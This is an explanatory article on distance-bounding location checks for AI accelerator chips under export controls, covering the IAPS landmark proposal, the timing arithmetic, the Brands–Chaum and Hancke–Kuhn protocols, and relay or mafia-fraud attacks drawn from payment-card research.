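# Relay, mafia-fraud and terrorist-fraud attacks on location checks for AI chips

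## How a timed reply limits how far away a chip can be

A distance-bounding test lets one device check that another is physically near. The first device sends an unpredictable number, the second returns an answer that depends on that number, and the first measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer can only have come from close by. Cryptographers developed these tests mostly for contactless cards and radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, and catalogued ways to cheat them. In a relay attack, someone forwards messages between the tester and a genuine device that is far away. This is usually called mafia fraud when the device's owner doesn't know about the attack. In terrorist fraud, the owner of the distant device helps the attacker but doesn't hand over the device's secret key.

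In the past few years, accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, have become a new target for the same test. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers send them there through third countries. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, conceded that computers containing his company's chips had reached China illegally. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer".

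Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia sells some chips directly, server builders such as Dell and Super Micro sell others, and a few large distributors supply a scattered network of small resellers around the world. Resellers can forge documents, and inspectors who visit a data centre can be deceived. In 2026, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Super Micro of setting up dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China. There is interest in an electronic check because stickers are easy to move, while a working chip that must respond to a fresh challenge is much harder to fake.

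### The landmark proposal

The leading proposal comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report compares three ways of locating a chip. The chip could work out its position from GPS satellites and report it, but researchers have built equipment that fakes GPS signals for about $200, and satellite signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre. The chip could instead report which mobile masts or wireless networks are in range, but this depends on protocols with a long record of abuse. Or a trusted server could time the chip's replies. Timing is by far the least accurate of the three, with errors of 10 to 1,000 km, but it does not require trusting the chip's own report of its location.

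The landmark is a trusted server at a known location. In distance-bounding terms, it is the verifier, which sends a question, times the reply and decides whether to accept it. The chip is the prover, which has to show that it is near the landmark.

A check begins when the landmark generates a challenge, a fresh random number that nobody could have guessed in advance. The landmark starts a clock as it sends the challenge to the host, the server that contains the chip and whose ordinary processor handles the network traffic. The host passes the challenge to the chip, the chip signs it, and the host sends the signed reply back. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and the elapsed time is the round-trip time.

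A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature covers this particular challenge, so a recording of an earlier reply would fail the check. In the proposal, the maker installs a different secret key in each chip, and that key is supposed never to leave the chip. The same key can also sign an attestation, which is a statement by the device about its identity and state, such as which software it is running. IAPS treats the location check as one kind of remote attestation.

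According to IAPS, a firmware update could probably adapt the security modules already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips to send timed replies. The landmarks could be ordinary servers, and IAPS thinks a few would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because restricted countries are far away. East Asia and Eastern Europe would need them more densely, roughly one per metropolitan area or subregion. IAPS estimates that the scheme would need several dozen landmarks at most, and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

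### From milliseconds to kilometres

Let *d* be the distance between landmark and chip, *v* the highest speed at which a signal can travel between them, *T* the round-trip time and *P* the processing time, which is the time the chip and its host need to produce the reply. The challenge takes at least *d*/*v* to get there. The reply takes at least *d*/*v* to get back. So

*T* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *P*,

and rearranging gives the distance bound:

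*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *P*) / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 km per second. That is 200 km per millisecond, and since the signal has to go out and come back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows 100 km of distance. (A verifier worried about links faster than fibre can put in a higher speed, at the price of a looser bound.)

If the landmark subtracts 1 ms for processing but a faster device needs only 0.1 ms, the device can be 90 km farther away than the calculated limit. The landmark should therefore subtract only the least time that any device could need, and it should not rely on the owner for that figure. Subtracting nothing is safer, because the limit is then larger than necessary but still valid. IAPS in effect does this with the simpler formula *D* = *T* × 200, where *T* is now the one-way time in milliseconds and *D* is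 the greatest possible distance in kilometres.

The simplest version of the scheme times a one-way trip. The chip sends a message that includes the current time, and the landmark compares it with the time of arrival. An owner who set the chip's clock a few milliseconds fast would shorten the apparent journey and make the chip seem closer. Timing a round trip prevents this because the landmark's clock measures both ends of the interval. IAPS notes that the scheme could rely on the landmark's timekeeping alone, and against a cheating owner it has to. The landmark must therefore be secure from tampering, since anyone who takes over the server can make it report whatever times they like.

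### Tokyo and Shanghai, seen from Osaka

IAPS gives an example using real network measurements. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, the average round trip takes 9.33 ms, or 4.665 ms each way. At 200 km per ms, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China, so the chip passes the check.

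Now suppose the company has quietly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time to the Osaka landmark is 24.24 ms, so the circle's radius grows to 4,848 km. The circle now includes most of China as well as Tokyo. The slow reply doesn't show where in the circle the chip is, but the regulator has a reason to look further because China can't be ruled out.

Even the good result depends slightly on outside knowledge. Part of North Korea lies within the 933 km circle, but the paper discounts it because the country is so poorly connected that a reply from there in under 5 ms would be very surprising. That is reasonable, but it relies on the quality of North Korea's networks rather than on the speed of light.

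Both figures are also far above the true distances. Osaka is about 400 km from Tokyo and roughly 1,360 km from Shanghai, which light in fibre could cover in 2 ms and 6.8 ms one way. Indirect cables, switches and queues took up the rest of the measured time. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that might pass through Stockholm twice and Munich once, travelling 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai is about 356 ms, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. At 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow cannot rule out any location.

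Slack is the reply time that a verifier accepts beyond the physical minimum for the claimed distance. A landmark in Osaka that accepts 9.33 ms from a chip supposedly 400 km away allows 5.33 ms of slack. An honest chip's reply uses that time up in network delays, but a cheat with a straighter cable could use it to keep the chip up to 533 km farther away than claimed.

Regulators can reduce the slack by connecting landmarks directly to a data centre's fibre, with as few routers in between as possible. They can also repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result. The IAPS figures are averages, but congestion only adds time, so a single quick reply to a fresh challenge is enough to establish the smaller circle.

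Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland. To confirm that a chip in Gdansk is not in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need the whole exchange, including signing, to finish in under 1 ms. If signing alone took 1 ms and the landmark made no allowance for it, an honest chip in the next room would fail. The Osaka times come from ordinary data-centre pings, which involve no signing, so a real deployment would have to account for the time signing takes.

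### Why delay can only push a chip outwards

A timed reply sets a maximum distance to the chip but no minimum, because anyone can delay a reply. Suppose the owner of the Shanghai chip wants it to pass for a chip in Tokyo. The reply has to be back in Osaka within 9.33 ms, but the round trip over fibre alone takes 13.6 ms, and no change to the server or its software will shorten the distance. The owner of the Tokyo chip could easily make it look as if it were in Shanghai by having the host hold each reply for 39 ms.

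Added delay matters a good deal when nobody knows roughly where a chip is. The estimated position then comes from combining measurements from several landmarks, and a well-chosen delay in the replies to some of them pulls the estimate away from the truth. IAPS cites 2010 work by Gill and colleagues, who shifted an apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection, only by lengthening round-trip times.

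The anti-smuggling problem is narrower, because the regulator starts from a registered location and wants to know only whether the chip is outside restricted territory. IAPS's remedy for added delay is a hard limit on response time. If the chip takes longer than a set number of milliseconds to reply to the landmark, the regulator cannot rule out that it is in a restricted place. The owner of a smuggled chip therefore gains nothing by adding delay, because a late reply leaves that possibility open.

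Legitimately located chips will also fail the check if their connections are poor, and the more often that happens, the harder it is to pick out a smuggled chip. A chip that never answers fails too, sometimes for innocent reasons. Huang told the senators that computers with Nvidia chips often sit in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective, but they also say the checks offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A regulator therefore has to decide how long a registered chip may go without answering before someone goes to look for it, because the physical limit on reply times doesn't settle that.

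### Adoption as of early December 2026

No American statute yet requires a location check. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* records that the bill cleared a House committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layman's reading of the March text, points out that location checks by ping are one option among about four and that periodic on-site audits are another, so the department could comply without timing anything. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people, reports that on 3 December the bill won the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence package, with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass the package.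 Separately, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that some foreign cloud providers specialising in AI must install Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming the identity and location of their chips. By Nvidia's count, the software covers more than 100,000 processors. It is less clear how the tool establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions data from the servers together with communications latency, while TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given neither a start date for the requirement nor the precise method of checking location during audits.

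Fleet Intelligence runs as a software agent on the cloud provider's own servers, and a landmark's challenge would likewise have to pass through a host that the chip's owner controls. The owner decides where that host sends the challenge next. IAPS divides a timing scheme into measuring distance and cryptographically proving identity, and focuses almost entirely on the first. For the second, it assumes that the chip can keep its key secret and leaves the detailed design to later work. The 933 km in the Osaka example limits the distance to whatever produced the reply. A valid signature shows that something with access to the right key signed the challenge, but someone could use a copied key to sign on another machine. The regulator has to know who or what sent the reply before the figure can count as evidence about the registered chip.

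## How distance-bounding protocols are built

A signature identifies the device that answered, but its response time is a poor measure of distance because the time needed to compute a signature varies. The landmark has to set its time limit by the slowest replies from honest chips so that they all pass. A cheater who can get a signature at the fastest speed can use the spare time to hide extra distance.

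*Security of Distance-Bounding*, a survey of the field by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues (2017), gives the example of a smart card that needs 100 ms to compute a reply. If that time varies by just 0.1 per cent, the round-trip time is uncertain by 0.1 ms. A radio signal travels 30 km in 0.1 ms, or 15 km each way, so the distance is uncertain by 15 km. (The survey prints 30,000 km, which appears to be an error.) This is far too imprecise to check that a card is within a metre of the reader.

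The prover's timed reply must be almost instantaneous, and a stranger must not be able to produce it. Sending the challenge straight back saves time, and a scheme called Echo worked this way, with a radio challenge and an ultrasound reply. But Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, point out that echoing a number requires no secret, so any device near the verifier could do it in the prover's place.

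### Brands and Chaum: commit, exchange, sign

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994), presented at a conference in 1993, introduced the first protocol to manage both. The protocol moves the signature out of the part that the verifier times. The version that guards against a dishonest prover has three steps.

1. The prover picks a string of *n* random bits, *M*, and sends the verifier a commitment to it. A commitment is a value computed from *M*, such as a cryptographic hash, that keeps *M* hidden but would expose any later change to it.
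2. The timed phase consists of *n* rounds. In round *i* the verifier sends one random bit, *C*ᵢ, and starts its clock. The prover returns *M*ᵢ unchanged if the challenge is 0 and flipped if the challenge is 1. The verifier stops its clock when this reply, *R*ᵢ, arrives.
3. With no clock running, the prover reveals *M* and signs the full list of challenges and replies. The verifier checks the signature, the commitment, the replies and the times.

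Flipping a bit takes a simple circuit almost no time. The signature can take a second or a minute without adding to the measured distance.

The commitment stops a distant prover from answering early. Without it, the prover could send a random reply before the challenge arrived, then work out which value of *M*ᵢ would make that reply correct. Once the prover has committed to *M*, it must either wait for the challenge or guess it.

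A relay attacker also has to guess. Suppose the real prover is honest but far away, and the attacker has one device beside the verifier and another beside the prover. Forwarding each bit would take too long, so the device beside the verifier must reply before the prover's answer to the real challenge can reach it.

The attacker's device beside the prover can send a guessed challenge bit ahead of time and work out *M*ᵢ from the reply. The attacker can then answer the verifier's real challenge correctly. But the prover signs the challenge it received, so if the guess was wrong, the signature will not match the verifier's record.

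Alternatively, the attacker can guess the reply and forward the real challenge late. The signature then covers the right challenge, but it also covers the prover's true reply, so the attack works only if the guess matches that reply.

Either guess is right half the time. The rounds are independent, so the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1/2)ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is 1 in 1,048,576.

### Hancke and Kuhn: two registers and a shared key

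Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for cheap RFID tags, which may be unable to compute public-key signatures. Such a tag might need several milliseconds to compute any cryptographic function, but the verifier can tolerate a timing variation of only tens of nanoseconds. The tag therefore does its cryptography before the timed phase begins.

The tag and the verifier share a secret key, *K*. The verifier sends a nonce, a number it will never use again. Both sides feed the key and the nonce into a pseudorandom function, which produces 2*n* bits that look random to anyone without the key. The first *n* bits go into register *R*⁰ and the other *n* into register *R*¹.

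After an agreed number of clock cycles, the verifier sends *n* challenge bits one at a time and times each reply. The tag answers a 0 with the next bit of *R*⁰ and a 1 with the next bit of *R*¹, then discards the other register's bit. In Hancke and Kuhn's worked example, *R*⁰ begins 1001 and *R*¹ begins 0111, so the challenges 0, 1, 0, 0 produce the replies 1, 1, 0, 1. The verifier has computed the same registers and can check each reply directly, so the protocol needs no final signature.

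Here a relay attacker does better than one half. The attacker can run the tag slightly ahead of schedule and send it a guessed challenge before the verifier sends the real one. Half the time the guess is right, and the attacker holds exactly the bit the verifier wants. The other half of the time the tag has returned a bit from the wrong register and destroyed the right one, so the attacker has to guess the reply, and succeeds half the time. The chance of a correct reply in one round is

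1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

and over *n* rounds it is (3/4)ⁿ. For *n* = 20 that comes to 0.0032, or about 1 in 315. An attacker is therefore some 3,300 times as likely to get through 20 rounds as under Brands and Chaum's protocol, and the verifier would need 49 rounds to bring the odds back to the same level.

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol gives an attacker an extra one-in-four chance of passing each round because it has no signature. Under Brands and Chaum, an attacker who guesses the challenge wrong fails even after giving the verifier the right reply, because the signed list of challenges reveals the wrong guess. Hancke and Kuhn's tag never reports which challenges it received, so an attacker who guesses wrong still has an even chance of passing that round.

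Avoine and colleagues call this trade-off sub-optimal, but adding rounds easily compensates for it. Hancke and Kuhn suggest 80 to 256 rounds. With 80, the attacker's chance of success is about one in ten billion.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can query the tag only once for each nonce. An attacker who ran the protocol twice with the same nonce and opposite challenges would learn both registers and could answer any challenge. These tags take their clock signal from the reader, so a dishonest reader could try to speed them up enough to fit in a second run. Hancke and Kuhn assume that the tag can at least detect a clock running at twice the normal rate. Where that assumption is doubtful, they have the tag add its own nonce to the computation, so that a second run produces fresh registers.

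### Nanoseconds in radio, milliseconds in fibre

Radio travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 cm of distance. *Secure localization literature review* (Alexandru, 2021) cites hardware that answers in under a nanosecond and so measures distance to within 15 cm.

This scale explains why both protocols use single bits. A longer message takes longer to send, and a dishonest prover can begin preparing its answer before the whole message has arrived. The radio channel can also be too slow. Hancke and Kuhn calculate that ordinary contactless cards, with a data bandwidth of about 300 kHz, could resolve distances only to around a kilometre, so they propose using very short, wideband pulses instead.

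Between a landmark and a data centre, a millisecond of delay corresponds to 100 km, so a microsecond corresponds to only 100 metres. A 10-gigabit link takes 1.2 microseconds to send a full 1,500-byte packet, which corresponds to 120 metres, and no export rule depends on a difference that small.

A landmark can therefore send one long challenge, say 256 random bits, and demand a reply of the same length. The chance of guessing the reply is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Even if the chip used Hancke and Kuhn's registers, which give an attacker a three-in-four chance of getting each bit right, the attacker would succeed only about once in 10³² attempts. One exchange is thus enough to rule out guessing. IAPS's implementation plan still has each landmark send about 20 pings, but only so that it can keep the fastest.

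Processing time matters far more. If an honest chip's reply time varies by 10 ms, the landmark has to allow for an extra 1,000 km of distance.

### How long an attestation takes

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce signed attestations. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the H100 does it. A small security processor inside the chip assembles a report on the chip's identity, firmware and security settings, then signs it with a key it derives from secrets in the silicon. Customers use the report to decide whether to trust a machine with confidential data, and a short delay does not harm them.

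The wait is very long compared with the delays a landmark measures. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for running AI models on confidential data, reports that 100 attestations of a server with an Nvidia H200 took an average of 1.1611 seconds each, with a standard deviation of 31.3 ms. The verifier ran on the same machine, so none of this was network delay.

At 100 km per millisecond, the average reply time corresponds to 116,000 km, nearly three times round the Earth. Even if the landmark could safely subtract the fixed part of that time, the variation would remain. One standard deviation corresponds to 3,130 km, more than twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. If the times follow a bell curve, a limit three standard deviations above the average would pass nearly every honest chip, but it would also let a cheat whose chip replied in the average time add 9,390 km to the distance.

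These figures overstate the GPU's share, because they also include the time for a separate attestation by the server's main processor and for checking both attestations. The landmark needs only the GPU's signing time, which the experiment did not measure separately.

Signing alone probably takes much less than a second. *EnclaveX* adds a further attestation in software, which also involves signing a statement and having it checked. That step averaged 14.7 ms, though with a very wide spread. Firmware that signed only the challenge, without compiling a full report, could therefore be far faster than a full attestation. But even a 14.7 ms delay corresponds to 1,470 km of distance.

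Other security hardware is no faster. Many ordinary computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for catching cheats in computer games, reports that an Intel TPM took an average of 2.10 seconds to produce a signed statement over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. That variation alone corresponds to a distance of 11,000 km. IAPS suggests keeping each AI chip's identity certificate in a TPM on the chip. That may be a sensible place for the certificate, but the landmark should not be timing the exchange while a module like this signs.

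### Timing first and signing afterwards

The standard remedy, from Brands and Chaum, carries over to AI chips with little change. The chip would commit to 256 random bits in advance. The landmark would send a 256-bit challenge, and the chip would flip its committed bits wherever the challenge had a 1 and return the result. The landmark would stop its clock when this reply arrived. The chip could then take a second or more to sign the challenge and its reply without affecting the measured distance.

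The slow computation can also be done before the timed challenges, as in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind for AI chips, with a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU. The chip and the verifier first agree on a temporary shared key, and each signs its part of that exchange with its permanent identity key. The chip then answers each timed challenge with a message encrypted and authenticated under the temporary key. Rajaraman and colleagues allow about 10 microseconds for this step, which corresponds to 1 km of distance.

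Once the signature adds little delay, the network connection becomes the main source of timing error. In Rajaraman and colleagues' simulations, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the 99.9th percentile was 39.28 ms on ordinary 5G, equivalent to a distance error of 3,928 km. A low-latency version of 5G reduced the gap to 2.60 ms, or 260 km. Most of the remaining delay came from the radio waiting for permission to transmit. The simulated cell contained only one device and no other traffic, and nobody has yet built the package. Still, the results suggest that fast cryptography can make the chip's own computation a minor part of the error.

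In the landmark proposal, replies go through the host instead. Rajaraman and colleagues object that the host's operating system, drivers and network card, along with the internet route, add timing variation. Moving the signature out of the timed phase does not reduce this variation.

### The same device must do both

When the timing and the signature are separate, the landmark has two pieces of evidence. The quick reply shows that some device is within a certain distance, and the signature shows that the registered chip took part. Together they locate the chip only if the same device sent the reply and produced the signature.

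Brands and Chaum connect the timed phase to the signature by having the prover sign the bits exchanged in that phase. This defeats an outsider who relays messages for an honest prover. But the prover needs only the random string *M*, not the signing key, to answer the timed challenges. A dishonest prover could therefore give *M* to a helper near the verifier and add the signature later from far away. Hancke and Kuhn note that neither version of Brands and Chaum's protocol prevents this, and they assume there are no such helpers in their own protocol. Later designers built protocols to deter provers from giving such help. Other researchers found that a dishonest prover can sometimes exploit the separation between the timed phase and the signature by using a bystander's timed replies as its own.

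With an AI chip, the person most likely to cheat is the owner, who is not supposed to know the chip's secrets. If the chip generates *M* internally and reveals it only after the timed phase, or uses a temporary key that never leaves the chip, the owner has no secret to give a helper beforehand. The link between timing and signature then depends on how well the hardware protects those secrets.

Whether a timed answer helps locate the GPU depends partly on which component sends it. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype of the landmark check already exists for the H100, and that Nvidia is developing its own version based on delays to its servers. They describe pings as empty messages. Any machine can answer an empty message, so a prompt answer does not show that the GPU was involved.

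In IAPS's plan, a chip first proves its identity with a certificate over an encrypted connection, and the landmarks then time a series of pings. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's CPU runs it. IAPS says the CPU must only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. But if the GPU signs every timed message, the measured time again includes the signing time. It would be better for the GPU to compute each timed reply in microseconds from a secret the CPU does not have.

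Suppose instead that the CPU alone answers the pings. The owner could keep the server in Tokyo and the GPU in Shanghai, connected by a network. The Osaka landmark would receive its replies within 9.33 ms, and the valid signature from Shanghai could arrive at any time because nothing would time it. IAPS notes that newer products with the CPU and GPU in one unit limit how far apart the two can be. Rajaraman and colleagues similarly put the radio, the key and the GPU in a single package, because the owner could lengthen any link between them.

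## Mafia fraud: relaying an honest device's answers

In mafia fraud, the prover is honest but too far away to pass the test, and an attacker makes it seem close by relaying messages between it and the verifier. The prover follows the protocol and cannot detect that the verifier is far away.

In 1976, the mathematician John Conway described how someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could hold their own against a grandmaster. The novice plays two grandmasters by post, taking White in one game and Black in the other, and copies each opponent's moves into the other game. The novice will either beat one of them or draw with both. As Avoine and colleagues recount, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied the trick to security in 1987. They used it against the Fiat–Shamir protocol, a method of proving one's identity without revealing a secret, and called the attack mafia fraud.

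The usual example is set in a restaurant. To pay $20 for lunch, Alice puts her bank card into a terminal that the waiter has tampered with. Meanwhile, the waiter's accomplice puts a fake card into a jeweller's terminal to buy a $2,000 diamond ring. The fake card and the waiter's terminal are in radio contact, so the jeweller's terminal is exchanging messages with Alice's card. Alice types her PIN, the waiter's equipment passes it to the accomplice, and Alice pays for the ring.

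The cryptography works correctly in this attack. Alice's card computes a correct response to the jeweller's terminal, and her bank finds nothing wrong with it. Encrypting the messages would not help, because the thieves don't need to read them. Avoine and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone alters messages by exploiting a protocol flaw that the designers can fix. A relay works without such a flaw, because a genuine signature is valid wherever the device is.

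### A relay against live card terminals

Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, built the restaurant attack and tried it on Chip and PIN, the British card payment system. The hardware cost less than $500, according to their poster. They bought the terminal second-hand on eBay for about $50, and the other parts were also on general sale.

With the consent of a merchant and a cardholder, the researchers used the equipment on a live shop terminal, and the payment went through. They also tested it on a handheld reader that bank customers use to log in to their accounts. Transactions still worked reliably with three seconds of delay added to every exchange. In three seconds, light could travel to a card 450,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and back.

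An obvious response is to shorten the time terminals wait for a reply. Drimer and Murdoch thought this worth doing but not sufficient. Much of what a card sends is predictable, so an attacker can collect those replies from the real card in advance and deliver them instantly. Only the timing of a reply that depends on the terminal's fresh random number gives any information about distance.

Even then, an attacker can speed up the genuine card. If a computation takes 100 ms and the attacker runs the card's clock 1 per cent fast, the reply is ready about 1 ms early, and light travels 300 km in that time. The same applies to any AI chip whose owner can speed up the part that computes the reply. This is another reason for a landmark not to subtract a generous allowance for processing time.

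Drimer and Murdoch's defence was a wired version of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, with 64 timed single-bit challenges. An attacker who guesses in advance has about one chance in 100 million of getting every bit right. Their prototype put the card's and the terminal's circuits on one chip, joined by cables of up to 2 metres. They calculated that an attacker who used every trick they had considered and sent signals at the speed of light would have to be within about 6 metres.

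Some of the tricks that worry card designers have little effect on a landmark's measurements. Drimer and Murdoch describe an attacker who reads each bit as soon as it begins to arrive and sends the answering bit as late as possible, gaining 37 microseconds. Light travels 11 km in that time, which is enough to relay a card's answers from a restaurant to a jeweller's shop, but rarely enough to conceal that a chip is in another country.

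### Relay protection in contactless cards

An attacker doesn't need the waiter if the card is contactless, because the attacker can reach it through a pocket. Mastercard counters this attack with a relay resistance protocol. Kuhn's slides, *Distance-bounding protocols*, reproduce its February 2016 specification. The reader sends a random number and times the card's reply. The reply contains a second random number and the card's figures for how long it takes to process and transmit a message. If the exchange takes too long, the reader may try twice more. The card later signs the timing figures so that an attacker in the middle can't change them.

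Kuhn complains that the specification never clearly defines when the timer should start and stop. He also describes a similar check in some access cards, which leaves 0.1 to 0.2 ms of slack. Even 0.1 ms lets a card 15 km away pass, so the check is a poor way to guard a door. For a landmark checking a chip's location, 0.1 ms of slack would be very good.

Researchers have disagreed about whether Mastercard's protocol works. In *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments* (2020), Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues published the first implementation and found it practical against relays at the speeds demonstrated by then. In *Practical EMV relay protection* (2022), Radu, Chothia and colleagues found that a test card's response time changed noticeably with its distance from the reader. (EMV is the payment standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.) A reader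 must accept cards held at awkward angles, so it has to allow for the slowest responses. An attacker can put the victim's card in the best position and use the time saved for the relay. With the test card, this was enough time to make a relay possible.

The two findings are compatible, and Chothia and Boureanu worked on both. Relays had become faster in the meantime, even with cheap equipment, and variation among honest cards limited how strict a reader could be. Radu and colleagues also reported that, as far as they knew, no commercial reader or customer's card yet used the protocol.

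Visa proposed a countermeasure that doesn't use timing and instead adds information to the card's signed payment data from the low-level radio exchange that begins every contactless transaction, on the assumption that an attacker's phone could not imitate that exchange. Radu and colleagues defeated it using ordinary phones, one of which they had modified to gain full control of its software. Visa replied that the proposal was meant to stop relays that use unmodified phones. A regulator should expect a similar result from any location check that relies on a detail of the connection, such as an internet address, being hard to copy.

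Radu and colleagues' own protocol, L1RP, combines the two companies' ideas. The reader times an exchange of random numbers in the low-level radio protocol, where cards respond faster and more consistently. The card then ties that exchange to the signed payment. The project's website, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, claims that Mastercard and EMVCo, which maintains the EMV standard, have accepted the design, and that it is being added to the international standard for contactless cards.

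The same study showed what an attacker can do when nothing measures distance. iPhones have a mode that lets passengers pay at ticket barriers without unlocking the phone. Radu and colleagues imitated a barrier, relayed the messages and altered a few of them, which let them charge a Visa card on a locked iPhone through an ordinary shop reader. They tested amounts up to £1,000. Apple and Visa each suggested that the other should fix the problem, and neither had fixed it when the study appeared.

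### The chip as honest prover and its owner as attacker

Research on payment cards usually treats a device and its owner as one party, the prover. With AI chips, it makes more sense to separate them. If the signing key can't leave the chip, and the chip signs only what its maker's firmware allows, then the chip is an honest prover. Its owner controls the host, the network equipment and the internet connection, so the owner is in the position of the relay attacker. Unlike Alice, the owner knows about the fraud, but still doesn't have the key and so can only do what any other relay attacker could, which is to pass the challenge to the chip and bring back its reply.

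In the landmark proposal, the host already forwards challenges and replies. If a host in Tokyo forwards the challenge to a chip in Shanghai instead of one in Tokyo, the messages are identical and only the response time differs.

Suppose a chip registered in Tokyo is actually in Shanghai, and its owner leaves a small server in the Tokyo data centre to receive challenges from the Osaka landmark and forward them to the chip. The server's internet address will show up in Tokyo, but each challenge must travel 400 km to Tokyo and then about 1,760 km to Shanghai, and the reply must come back the same way. In perfectly straight fibre, the round trip takes 21.6 ms, compared with 13.6 ms if the landmark contacted Shanghai directly. Because relaying makes the chip look farther away, IAPS's implementation plan dismisses virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, which reroute traffic through another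 machine, as ways of defeating the check.

Studies of ordinary internet traffic support this. Weinberg and Cho used timing to check where commercial proxy servers were. A third were definitely not in the countries their operators advertised, and another third might not have been. In *CPV*, a 2015 study of location checks for websites, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot assumed an adversary who controls the device and can use proxies and VPNs. In tests with machines in the United States and Canada, their method rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97 per cent) made more than 200 km from the claimed location.

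The remaining danger is that the owner finds a connection faster than the one the regulator had in mind.

### One round trip at different speeds

The distance limit depends on the signal speed the regulator assumes. Suppose a reply takes 10 ms, or 5 ms each way. The chip could be up to 1,500 km away if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum (300 km per millisecond), or up to 1,000 km away if it travels at the speed of light in fibre.

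Real traffic is slower than either. Abdou and colleagues cite an approximation of four-ninths the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133 km per millisecond, which would put the chip within 667 km. On a slower network, a regulator might measure only 100 km per millisecond each way and conclude that the chip was within 500 km.

The table gives the same conversions for the average round trip of 9.33 ms between Osaka and Tokyo.

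| Assumed speed | Km per ms, one way | Limit from 10 ms | Limit from 9.33 ms | What could beat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 300 | 1,500 km | 1,400 km | Nothing |
| Light in fibre | 200 | 1,000 km | 933 km | A direct radio or laser link |
| Typical internet traffic | 133 | 667 km | 622 km | A direct, uncongested fibre |
| A slower network | 100 | 500 km | 467 km | A direct, uncongested fibre |

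The smaller circles are safe only if the owner's connection is no better than average. A regulator who assumes 100 km per millisecond will place a chip within 500 km after a 10 ms round trip, but a straight fibre could have carried the reply from 1,000 km away, so the chip could be up to 500 km outside the circle.

IAPS's implementation plan nevertheless recommends calibrating the system on ordinary traffic. The landmarks would ping one another over known distances, and the operator would fit a curve giving the greatest likely distance for each delay. About 95 per cent of the observations would fall under the curve, so about one in 20 honest measurements would come from farther away than the curve allows. Such a curve is a good way to estimate where an honest chip is, but it does not set a physical limit on where a dishonest owner could have put one.

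### Can a 9.33 ms reply come from China?

At fibre speed, the 933 km limit rules out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka. At vacuum speed, the limit is 1,400 km, so Shanghai is about 40 km inside it. Light in a vacuum would need about 9.1 ms for the round trip, leaving roughly a quarter of a millisecond for everything else.

A relay could hardly exploit that margin. Light travels more slowly in fibre than in a vacuum, so about 75 km of fibre anywhere along the route would use up the quarter of a millisecond, even if the chip computed its reply instantly. The rest of the route would have to be an almost perfectly straight radio or laser link, much of it across open sea.

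But Yanji, a Chinese city near the North Korean border, is closer to Osaka than Shanghai is, at about 1,050 km. A round trip takes 10.5 ms in straight fibre, so the fibre limit still excludes Yanji, though by a much smaller margin. In a vacuum, the trip takes 7 ms, which would leave an attacker more than 2 ms to spare. If the regulator insists on the vacuum limit, which no technology could beat, it can't conclude from the Tokyo chip's reply that the chip is outside China.

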